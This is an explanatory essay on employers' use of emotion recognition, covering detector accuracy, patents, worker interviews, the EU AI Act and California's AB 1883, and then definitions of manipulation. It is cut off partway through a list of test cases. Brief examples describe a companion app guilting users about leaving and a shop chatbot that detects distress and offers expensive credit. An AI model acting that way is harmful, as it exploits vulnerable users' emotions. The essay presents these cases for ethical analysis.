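Inaccurate systems also harm people, and a more accurate one may harm fewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, the detector found 40 distressed people and wrongly flagged 95 others. A cruder detector, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, would find 30 and wrongly flag about 238. If the employer penalised everyone flagged, the better detector would harm 135 people, compared with about 268 for the cruder one.

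The better detector exposes ten more people who really are distressed, but it avoids 143 false flags. It would do more harm overall only if exposing a distressed person did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false flag. Greater accuracy could also increase the total harm by persuading more employers to use such software, but the number of employers using it would have to roughly double to cancel out the improvement.

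Low accuracy may not deter employers from using emotion recognition. Latif and colleagues reported in 2022, when models were much weaker than today's, that companies were already using it to screen job candidates and to monitor employees' stress and performance.

Greater accuracy matters more when a misuser wants to act on a particular person's feelings, because a wrong reading wastes the effort. A manager who wants to discourage one employee from complaining, for instance, needs to know whether that employee is angry, frightened or tired. Other exploitation requires no emotion recognition. For example, a companion app can try to make every user feel guilty about saying goodbye.

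### What separates support from surveillance

A helpful and a harmful burnout detector can use the same model. Developers can limit what it reports, for example by giving an overall score and leaving out mental distance, but anyone with a copy of the model can remove those limits.

The data can be the same too, although its source matters. Practitioners write frankly on Reddit because they are talking to peers, under pseudonyms and away from their employers. Mehjabin and colleagues argue that if employers monitored this writing, they would destroy the conditions that make it possible. The same objection applies to messages to a counsellor, and less strongly to a public record of code changes.

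Who receives the score matters more. Sanko and colleagues want a flag to prompt contributors to reflect and perhaps take a break, not to lead someone else to start an evaluation. They tolerate many false alarms because each one leads only to a brief check-in. That is reasonable if only the contributor sees the score, but someone could lose a promotion if a false alarm reaches a manager. The paper is not entirely consistent on this, since it also recommends the detector to projects that want to monitor burnout across all their contributors.

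Sending results to a suitable recipient is not enough, however. Kintsugi sent its results to clinicians, who have a duty to help, but its presentation described the process as "invisible to the patient", and patients cannot refuse an analysis they do not know about.

Whether the use helps or harms a person depends on what happens to them afterwards. A manager who sees a high burnout score may hire more staff, or may quietly stop giving the employee important work. Employees often cannot tell which has happened, because people who miss out on a promotion rarely learn the real reason. They can more easily check who receives the scores than how a manager uses them. Even an employer that promises to use burnout scores only to reduce workloads still has a list of people who may be about to leave.

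## Monitoring employees' emotions

To identify employees who may be about to leave, an employer needs software that collects and scores their words, then sends the scores to someone. Vendors often obscure how they do this, but patent applicants have to describe it. Boyd and Andalibi's *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (2023) examines 86 US patent applications, dated 1998 to 2020, for technology that could recognise the emotions of workers or job candidates. The applications describe what inventors hoped to build, and many of the systems may never have existed.

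### From a message to a personnel decision

Text was the most common input, used in about 40 of the patent applications, followed by speech (37) and images of faces (25). Others used heart rate, posture or keystrokes, and most combined several inputs. One applicant's list included the weather, purchase history, family information and criminal records. Boyd and Andalibi suspect that applicants write such long lists partly to block competitors, but a company that built the system would still have the option of collecting everything on its list.

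The software then prepares the data for scoring. Chat and email need little preparation. For calls, software can transcribe the words and analyse the voice. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes, in connection with advertising, a wearable device patented by Meta that would do both and would analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing. For video, software can track points on the face such as smile lines and eyebrows, a method Microsoft describes in a patent application covered in The Daily Upside's *Microsoft may use emotion detection for richer work meetings*.

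Next, a classifier or language model assigns a label or number to each message or section of a call. One system Boyd and Andalibi examined gives separate empathy scores based on voice, word choice and face, as well as an overall score. Some systems report only unwelcome states, such as anger, conflict or a "negative attitude to work". These systems can record only a worker's bad moments, and may penalise someone for sharing a customer's frustration, even if the customer needs that response.

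The system also needs a rule for combining scores. Suppose it rates each message for resentment from 0 to 1 and gives the weekend message 0.7. In the same week, the sender writes one other message that scores 0.7 and 38 that score 0.1. The average is (2 × 0.7 + 38 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.13, so a rule that flags averages above 0.3 would not flag the sender, but a rule that flags anyone with two messages above 0.6 would. Whoever sets the rule therefore affects who gets flagged as much as the model does.

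Different people may see the results. Of the applications, 36 produce a report or visualisation, and 24 send recommendations to the worker. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) note in *Emotion AI at Work* that some commercial systems give supervisors and department heads access, while security programs that look for insider threats may restrict it further.

In 23 of the applications, the results could directly affect someone's job. Nineteen applicants expected employers to use them in performance evaluations, and others proposed having a supervisor step in or having the system alert security staff or the police. One suggested using the scores for "laying-off underperforming employees" and for promoting people with a positive attitude towards customers. Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) warn in *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* that employers can also automate the tallying of minor infractions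 for discipline. A run of slightly low scores could then lead to discipline even if no single call would.

Uses of emotion recognition that sound harmless can also wear workers down. Some systems would route angry callers to the workers who handle them best, so the most skilled workers would face the most anger. Boyd and Andalibi argue that this could burn them out.

### Systems in use and systems on paper

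The clearest evidence that employers use emotion recognition comes from call centres. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 US workers in 2021, six of whom said software at their workplace inferred how they felt. One customer service representative received a whispered prompt to smile more when the software judged that she wasn't "perky enough". Another worked in a call centre that analysed video from employees' webcams. Outside call centres, a teacher said her employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, and a healthcare aide described real-time analysis of her interactions with patients. These are the workers' own accounts, and workers cannot always tell what the software infers.

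Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, a report that Knowable Magazine first published in 2026, also describes employers tracking the tone and pitch of conversations with customers. Some of its other examples resemble emotion recognition but measure something else. Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, checks whether cashiers say please and thank you, which requires only recognising words. AI systems monitor many delivery drivers, and an Australian mining company uses headbands that track brainwaves to detect fatigue. Fatigue is not an emotion, but a camera that checks whether a driver is awake could also supply images to emotion software.

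Most of the evidence on meetings and offices concerns patents and proposals. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists patent filings by Microsoft for recording body language and expressions in meetings, by Amazon for tracking emotions through the voice, and by Nvidia for inferring them from audio. The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance* reports that Snap has sought a patent on "emotion recognition for workforce analytics", with call-centre employees as the example. Most patents never become products, and Microsoft made a similar point about its own application in the BBC's *Microsoft files patent to record and score meetings on body language*.

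The office-space company WeWork built a prototype that judged workers' moods from their faces, but an uncomfortable smile was enough for a high score, and the idea never took off. The Irish Times reports that the start-up Imentiv AI already offers to infer job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. This doesn't show how many employers buy the product or whether it works.

Data on how many employers use emotion recognition are poor. Boyd and Andalibi, like Roemmich and colleagues, repeat an industry forecast that half of employers would use it by 2024. The Irish Times cites a Gartner figure that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but this includes tracking their location and logging their keystrokes. Lansing's *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (2026) describes a California report that names dozens of monitoring platforms. Some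 monitoring systems collect facial features or voice characteristics, often without workers' knowledge. An employer could use that data to infer emotions, but collecting it does not prove that anyone does.

### Emotional labour and emotional privacy

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in 1979 for the work of producing or suppressing feelings to show the emotion a job requires. Workers may change only their expression, which researchers call surface acting, or try to change the feeling itself, which is called deep acting. Boyd and Andalibi cite research that links emotional labour to stress, burnout and lower job satisfaction.

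A worker who hides resentment behind "Happy to help, as ever" is performing emotional labour. The message meets the manager's expectation of cheerfulness and protects the worker, because the manager learns only what the worker chooses to show. Roemmich and colleagues found that workers use emotional labour to preserve "emotional privacy", or privacy over their emotions. Software that detects the resentment behind the polite wording removes this protection and lets the employer demand more emotional labour.

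The teacher had to control her face and lower her voice so that the software would not reveal, for example, that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan. Her employer told teachers when they were not expressing themselves "the right way" and warned that they might not be rehired. She came to feel that she was not even allowed to be angry at work, because one heated day would lead to an investigation. The healthcare aide and the customer service representative who received the whispered prompts, both Black women, had to stay positive with patients or customers who mistreated them because of their race.

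The participants mainly objected that their feelings were irrelevant to the employer, which had no business inferring them. A media services associate said that as long as he did his job, it should not matter whether he felt good or bad. A social worker did not mind surveys, because she could choose whether to answer, but she objected to software that analyzed how she wrote or how her body responded. Another teacher disliked emotion monitoring even if it revealed that she was happy, because she did not think anybody needed to know that either.

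The interviews lasted about 90 minutes, and the researchers avoided words such as "surveillance" unless the participant used them first. They recruited people who knew about employer monitoring in general, which reduced the risk of attracting only people worried about emotion recognition. However, nine of the 15 participants responded to imagined scenarios based on monitoring they already knew. Five of the other six worked with customers, pupils or patients, so their employers had an obvious reason to care how these workers came across. The study can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often, and a software developer who doesn't deal with customers might have a very different experience.

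### Harms that better accuracy would not fix

The healthcare aide described a colleague whose pregnancy affected her mood at work. The employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, and she felt forced to disclose the pregnancy to explain them. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. The software had apparently detected a real change, so a more accurate version would probably not have helped her.

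An immigration officer in a study by Roemmich and colleagues feared that emotion recognition would expose officers who disagreed with changes at work, and a perfectly accurate system would expose all of them. The researchers conclude that these harms do not depend on how accurately the software recognises emotions. Workers who believe it can reveal their feelings change their behaviour whether or not it works.

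Accuracy still matters for other harms. A manufacturing team leader said that people often thought she was upset when she was happy, and she worried that software would make the same mistake. Better recognition would help her, though it would expose the immigration officer. Boyd and Andalibi add that errors create extra emotional labour, because workers have to manage their expressions both for the people in the room and for software that interprets the same face differently. Groups for whom the software is less accurate would have to do more of this work.

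An observant manager might have noticed the pregnant woman's mood without any software, and the wrong in her case was largely how her employer treated her. But software can monitor the whole working day, not just the part a manager sees, and leave a record. An audit manager whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed recalled having to dismiss a woman without cause, and thought emotion data would help to "build a case" in similar situations. Such a record could make an unfair dismissal look justified even if the manager had already made the decision for other reasons.

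### The case for monitoring

Employers' argument for monitoring is strongest in dangerous work. The Australian mining company reported that its headbands had reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. The manufacturing team leader, despite her worries about her own face, also thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around heavy machinery. Fatigue creates an immediate danger, and the useful response is to stop work for a while, which doesn't require an employer to know whether the person is also resentful or unhappy at home.

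Monitoring can backfire even when it is meant to improve safety. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limits on driving hours but more likely to crash.

Preventing burnout is a weaker argument for monitoring emotions. In 2024, the office-booth maker Framery presented a proposed phone booth that would sense mood and stress as a way to prevent burnout. A critic told Fortune (2024) that such monitoring would "definitely be abused". A social worker in Roemmich and colleagues' study thought that such wellness tools shift responsibility onto workers when the real problem is the workload.

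Monitoring may also add to the stress it is meant to detect. A 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid combined studies of more than 23,000 people and found that monitoring of any type tended to increase stress, while the amount of monitoring had no correlation with performance. Most of this research concerns the monitoring of location, keystrokes or output, so it does not show whether a well-designed burnout detector would help. But the maker of such a detector should have to show that it relieves more stress than it causes.

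In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork, top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% after they were allowed, without explanation, to turn off monitoring software. It did not fall when the researchers presented the same freedom as a reward for impressive work. The researchers concluded that spending on good managers could be worth more than spending on monitoring software.

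The remaining argument is that employers need honest feedback. Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, argues in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that behaviour reveals more than surveys, which capture what people consciously report. Language models can now extract from ordinary comments how strongly people feel about an issue and what they intend to do. A company might learn that staff hate a new rota months before anyone says so in a survey.

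However, this feedback is most revealing when people do not know anyone is collecting it. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages* that message monitoring has a "chilling effect" on what people say. The call-centre worker with the webcam said that he and his colleagues criticised the system only in person, so that it could not record them. An employer that discloses its analysis may therefore mostly measure what employees are willing to let it see, unless they already trust the employer.

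### Whether listening differs from monitoring

Granger distinguishes "listening" from "monitoring". Listening is disclosed to staff, produces only aggregate results and carries no penalties, while monitoring is often secret and punitive. Granger's example of listening is a company that runs a quarterly webinar and tells staff it will analyse the questions and chat for common themes. Qualtrics, which sells software for analysing employee feedback, has an interest in this distinction, but the conditions are reasonable.

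Ravid's meta-analysis found that workers who understood how their employer monitored them and how it would use the data had a greater sense of fairness and job satisfaction. But workers who know about monitoring may still not be free to refuse it. The webcam call centre asked employees to sign a consent form, but they had to sign to keep their jobs, and one colleague who did not want to sign had to leave. People in the webinar example can stay quiet, but employees cannot do that in the chat channel where they receive their work.

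An employer may not know what it should disclose. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes an investigation by three universities into common monitoring programs. Some of the programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly saying so.

Reporting only group averages protects individuals less in small teams. Suppose a dashboard shows average resentment for any group of at least five people. A team of six has an average of 0.30. The manager filters out the team's only part-time member, and the average for the other five is 0.20. The part-timer's score must be 6 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.20 = 0.80, although the dashboard never displayed it. That score can also be wrong about how the person feels, because the subtraction recovers only what the software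 assigned.

The employer can prevent this calculation by fixing the groups and removing the filters. But when someone joins or leaves, a manager can still roughly estimate that person's score by comparing the averages before and after. Written themes can be even more revealing. If the dashboard reports "resentment about weekend work" and only one person on the team works weekends, the manager can infer whose resentment it is without any calculation.

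Averaging scores over large groups solves most of these problems, as long as nobody can see the individual scores. A system that rates each message before averaging produces individual scores. If the employer keeps them, or keeps the messages and can run the software again, it can later look up any employee's scores.

The promise of no penalties is therefore the hardest to rely on. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies, told the Irish Times that cameras which track expressions could be useful if employers did not use them for "negative feedback". But if an employer promotes people who seem enthusiastic, others lose out without receiving any negative feedback. At the webcam call centre, one employee's performance review combined emotion tracking with other data and suggested that the employee was dissatisfied with the job, which is the kind of information a listening program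 is meant to collect. Management then began to doubt whether the employee was suited to the role.

An employer can also collect data for one purpose and later use it for another. Granger recommends that employers use what they learn to improve working conditions first, but also says that employers trying to predict who will perform well or leave should combine survey answers, behavioural data and written comments. During layoffs, a manager could use those predictions to help choose whom to dismiss.

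A lawsuit against Meta concerns a similar use of workplace data, although it is not about emotion recognition. Twenty-six employees allege that the company scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messaging and email, then used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge refused to stop the layoffs but said the lawsuit raised "serious questions". The claims were still allegations when Human Resources Director described the suit on 19 October 2026. Separately, the Irish Times reports that Meta says that, after staff complained, it scaled back a plan to collect mouse movements, keystrokes and other actions.

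If the allegations are true, they show that an employer can use ordinary work messages to help select people for layoffs without inferring how anyone feels. Emotion scores would add another way to rank the same people. They would also be harder to dispute than productivity scores, because an employee can challenge a low productivity score with finished work but has little evidence to offer against a score for resentment.

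An employer's claim to be listening to employees is more credible when it limits what it can do with their data. It could report only on large, fixed groups, delete individual scores once it has the averages, and keep the results separate from personnel files. Employee representatives could check that it does so. Northeastern University, one of the three universities behind the data-sharing investigation, quotes a call for "hard limits" on what employers can collect, how long they can keep it and who can receive it. An employer that has kept only last quarter's average for a department of 500 has much less to misuse than one that still has every message and can start monitoring whenever it chooses.

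## Which emotional inferences at work the law forbids

An employer can drop a voluntary limit on emotion recognition, but two recent laws make some limits mandatory. The European Union's AI Act bans employers from inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, which does not include the wording of a message. California's AB 1883, signed on 30 September 2026, bars AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states, including tools that collect their messages. An employer in Lyon may therefore run software over "Happy to help, as ever." and record that the sender seems resentful, provided it complies with data-protection law, but from January 2027 an employer in Los Angeles generally may not.

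### The EU ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The original 2021 proposal did not include the ban (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025.

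The article does not mention biometric data. The limit to such data comes from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data". The Commission applies this definition to the ban so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Biometric data means personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that amendments in July 2026 left both definitions unchanged.

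Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotion from how a person types, but not software that analyses the words of a message. The Commission's example of text analysis is a system that judges the tone of an article, which is not much like reading staff chat. But the guidelines also exclude from the ban all inference of emotions or sentiments without biometric data, so an employer could probably transcribe calls and analyse only the words. The exclusion is large, because text was the most common input in the patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi examined.

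The ban on inferring emotions from biometric data protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job candidates as well as employees, and it applies in virtual workplaces. An employer's good intentions do not exempt a system. For example, the European Commission lists as prohibited a system that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls to prevent conflict. Consent is not one of the exceptions, and the European Commission (2026) confirms in its guidelines on transparency that telling workers about a banned system does not make it lawful.

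Averaging workers' scores probably doesn't stop a system from counting as emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a system that scans the voices, faces and movements of a concert audience to find areas where the mood is turning aggressive. The Commission counts this as emotion recognition because the system screens individuals to assess the crowd. A dashboard that rates each worker's face before averaging the scores works in the same way.

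Counting smiles is not emotion recognition unless the software uses them to infer a feeling. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that tracks how often its presenters smile at the camera. A call centre could presumably count its workers' smiles and prompt anyone who smiled too little. The workers would have to perform much the same emotional labour as if the software had judged them unhappy.

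The European Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices that carry the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU product rules. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress where it poses a specific risk, for example around dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the data to assess performance. General stress monitoring and systems to detect burnout or depression at work remain prohibited.

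The guidelines also allow a call centre to analyse workers' emotions for their personal training, a use the article does not mention, provided the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect assessment or promotion. Relying on this is risky for an employer because the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

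### Whether the ban covers intentions

*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, argues that the ban seems not to cover inferred intentions because the article mentions only emotions. Its example is software that concludes from an employee's face in video calls that the employee means to resign. The European Commission, however, states that the ban covers "emotions or intentions". The Dutch data-protection authority took the same view in 2024, according to comments that EPIC (2024), a US privacy organisation, submitted to it.

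The wording of the article supports the Future of Privacy Forum's view that the ban does not cover inferring intentions. But the forum also accepts that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, and that limit comes from the same definition that includes the word "intentions". Applying only one part of the definition is hard to justify. A court that ignored the definition would exclude intentions but might extend the ban to inferences from text.

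The difference matters less if the software first detects resentment and then predicts a resignation, because it has still inferred an emotion. But a system trained directly on recordings of people who later resigned might never label an emotion. If the forum is right, the ban would not cover that system, although the AI Act would still classify it as high-risk, which carries extra duties.

The meaning of "biometric data" is also disputed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it allows someone to be uniquely identified or confirms their identity. The Commission says the AI Act has no such requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, according to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. Under the GDPR's narrower definition,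 a webcam system that rates expressions but cannot identify anyone would fall outside the ban.

### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). It also bars them from using such tools to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous-system activity. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm note Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*.

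A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system that collects, or helps collect, employee data, activities, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. This clearly includes software that monitors staff chat for resentment.

It is less obvious whether the law applies when an employer exports a year of chat messages and asks a general-purpose language model which employees resent weekend work. The model inferred the emotions but arguably collected nothing, because the chat system, which may not use AI, had already collected the messages. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's labour laws, could treat the two as a single system. The broad definition supports that reading but does not settle the question.

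The law does not define "emotional state". An intention to resign is not obviously one, so an employer might argue that predicting resignations from messages is legal if the software never labels a feeling. Earlier versions of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would also have banned inferences from a worker's gait and inferences about whether workers were engaging in legally protected activity, but legislators removed both bans.

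They also changed the safety clause. In April 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotional states. The enacted clause allows a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This most naturally means that a safety tool may now infer emotions, and the removal of the earlier condition supports that reading. Since the law does not define safety, an employer might try to justify general stress monitoring as a safety measure. The Commission's guidelines rule out that justification in the EU.

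California has no separate medical exception. It exempts work on aircraft for national airspace and on products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. This exemption applies only if the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations. For an employer that analyses the messages of 1,000 employees, the maximum would be $500 if the whole programme were one violation, $500,000 if each employee counted separately, and $125 million if each employee counted again on each of 250 working days. Barnes & Thornburg also note that penalties could add up in this way. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

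Senate amendments removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The enacted text still includes employees among those who "may recover a penalty", but does not make clear how they would do so. In the EU, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

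### The same cases under both laws

The table applies the Commission's interpretation of the EU ban and the enacted text of AB 1883. Every case except the fatigue one involves an employer using AI to infer how someone feels.

| Case | EU workplace ban | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam in meetings | Banned | Banned |
| Employees' voice tone on calls | Banned, except for isolated personal training | Banned, with no training exception |
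| Typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Words of chat messages | Outside the ban | Banned |
| Job interview | Banned for face or voice; words alone are outside | Probably outside for external applicants |
| Burnout screening | Banned with biometric data; otherwise outside | Unclear |
| Driver fatigue | Outside, as a physical state | Camera probably allowed; brainwave sensor needs the safety clause |
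| Customers' voices, with staff also captured | Outside if aimed at customers and staff have safeguards | Unclear; deliberate analysis of staff is banned |

The result for interviews differs because California defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer". An outside applicant does not fit that definition, but someone interviewing for a promotion does.

In the EU, whether the ban covers a burnout detector depends on the type of data it uses. An employer could not legally use a phone booth like the one Framery proposed if it inferred stress from workers' biometric data. The ban would not cover the burnout detector for GitHub, which uses no biometric data, even if a manager received every score. In California, the employer could argue that exhaustion is not an emotional state, or that the screening protects safety. An employee might reply that a detector that looks for despair in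 messages plainly infers emotion.

The Commission excludes fatigue from emotion recognition. Under California's law, a camera that detects a driver's eyes closing does not infer an emotional state either. However, headbands like those at the Australian mining company would collect neural data, so a Californian employer would have to rely on the safety clause to use them.

Call software often records both speakers. The European Commission allows a call centre to detect customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with it. It also accepts that a system aimed at other people may capture employees, such as stadium security staff, if this is unavoidable, the operator takes precautions and the employees are not harmed as a result.

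An employer could still judge workers by how angry their customers sound, without analysing the workers' voices. The EU ban would probably not prevent this. California's might, because it forbids using a tool "on employees" to infer "an individual's" emotional state, and a customer is an individual, though legislators may not have intended this.

### Whether the reasons for the bans apply to text

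The AI Act's recitals give two main reasons for the EU ban. The first is that the science is weak. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so inconsistently, which makes the systems unreliable and hard to generalise. The second is unequal power, since workers depend on the employer analysing them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee likewise called the practices the bill targeted "invasive and scientifically questionable".

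The scientific objection to inferring emotion from faces and voices also applies to much workplace text, because models often misread dialect and concealed emotion. The objection is weaker when the employer has a long email thread to analyze, and it would weaken for faces and voices too if recognition improved.

Employers have power over employees regardless of how accurate emotion recognition is or what data it uses. Employees cannot avoid the company's chat channel any more than its webcam. Limits on inferring emotions from text may be even more urgent, because the employer already has the messages and needs no cameras or sensors.

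One argument for treating text differently from faces and voices is that people control their words more easily. But that control protects workers less when software tries to infer feelings they haven't stated.

A ban on text analysis can prohibit useful tools. For example, an employer might provide a writing assistant that warns employees when a draft email sounds angry. Because the assistant infers an emotional state from their communications, it might violate AB 1883 even if the employer never sees the result. A narrower ban could cover systems that report workers' emotions to the employer and still allow private writing help.

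The unequal power between employers and workers is the stronger reason for the EU ban, and it does not justify limiting the ban to biometric data. EU countries can go further without an amendment to the AI Act, which expressly lets them adopt rules, and allow collective agreements, that are more favourable to workers.

### What governs text in the EU meanwhile

Text analysis outside the ban may still be high-risk under the AI Act, because that category includes systems intended for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, or for decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems say that a system is still in this category if a manager formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the system's output. Failing to promote someone can also count as a decision.

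High-risk systems remain legal if they meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements will not apply to workplace systems until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

The GDPR already applies to emotion analysis of text as well as voices. The clearest example of its effect is a Hungarian decision of 8 February 2022 against Budapest Bank. The bank recorded all its customer service calls, and every night software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the customer's emotional state. EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how the software then ranked people by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back. The system kept the results for 45 days.

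The bank told callers nothing about this analysis and gave them no way to object. Its own assessment had found a high risk to people's rights, but the bank had not put the listed precautions into practice. The Hungarian data-protection authority found breaches of the rules on lawful processing, transparency, purpose and the right to object, among others. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could comply with the GDPR, and fined it about €650,000.

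The bank also used the results to rate the quality of work and make call staff more efficient, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority said that analysing employees' emotions required a separate balancing of interests because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The AI Act would now ban a system that inferred the employees' own emotions from their voices.

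The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not expressly classify it as biometric, so its reasoning extends readily to chat messages. An employer that secretly scored messages for resentment would face the same objections about transparency and purpose, and would have to show that its interests outweighed those of its staff. But the GDPR does not prohibit such scoring outright, so an employer with a good enough justification and proper safeguards could try to defend it. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act would not allow that defence for voices or faces outside the medical and safety exceptions.

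### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine or order under the workplace ban, though a national authority may have warned an employer or opened an investigation without announcing it. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Budapest Bank as a similar case, but that decision came three years before the ban and applied the GDPR.

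The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that employers are complying. Workers may not know they have anything to report, and regulators may struggle to classify products with several functions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting-transcription tool. In California, the Labor Commissioner cannot begin enforcing AB 1883 until it takes effect in January.

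## Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Outside workplaces and schools, the AI Act does not generally forbid companies to infer people's emotions. A company that detects distress in a customer's messages can use it to explain its product more patiently, or to sell the customer something they would refuse if they were not distressed. Whether that sale is persuasion, manipulation or exploitation depends on definitions that philosophers still dispute.

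### Defining the terms

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can weigh. Sunstein (2015) adds in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that the persuader must present those reasons "in a sufficiently fair and neutral way". Coercion uses force or threats to leave a person without an acceptable alternative.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulating someone "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", whereas coercion interferes with the person's options. This doesn't explain what counts as perverting a decision, and much influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion seems harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which makes a good impression but tells the interviewer little about what the candidate is usually like.

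Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of a vulnerability, and it can occur without manipulation. For example, a locksmith who normally charges £150 for a night call might demand £900 from a parent locked out in the rain with a baby. The parent understands the offer, considers the alternatives and pays. The locksmith has not interfered with the parent's reasoning, but can charge the extra £750 because the parent is desperate. Manipulation can also occur without exploitation. To get a patient to accept a necessary operation, a surgeon might mention its 90% survival rate and not its 10% death rate. That may be manipulative, but the surgeon takes no unfair advantage of the patient.

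The word "unfair" makes this definition partly a moral judgment. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, would rather define such words by objective facts, so that calling something exploitation leaves open whether it is wrong. One relevant fact is whether the terms of a deal are worse than the same person would get when not vulnerable. This is not decisive, since a lender may charge a poor customer more because the risk of default is higher.

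### What makes influence manipulative

Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues that an attempt to influence a choice is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate, and that the further it falls short, the more manipulative it is. Manipulators often aim at what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and automatic, and try to avoid the slower, reflective System 2. They can do this with true statements. For example, officials might warn people that failing to change a habit will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, because a tripling sounds more alarming than an increase of 2 in 100,000. The warning might still be justified if it saved lives.

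*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Exploiting a weakness here means making use of it, whether or not the advantage is unfair. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. People who do not notice an influence cannot allow for it, and may act on someone else's reasons while believing those reasons are their own.

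In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Manipulators try to move a lever away from the setting they consider ideal for the other person. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, because anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it is irrelevant to the choice.

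### Four test cases

- **The friend.** Someone has to tell a friend that they did not get a job, and waits until the friend has calmed down after an argument.
- **The campaign.** A political campaign infers from online posts which voters are afraid of losing hospital care. It sends them an accurate warning that its opponent plans to close the local emergency department.
- **The chatbot.** A customer tells an online shop's chatbot that their washing machine has broken. The chatbot detects distress and immediately offers expensive credit on a new one.
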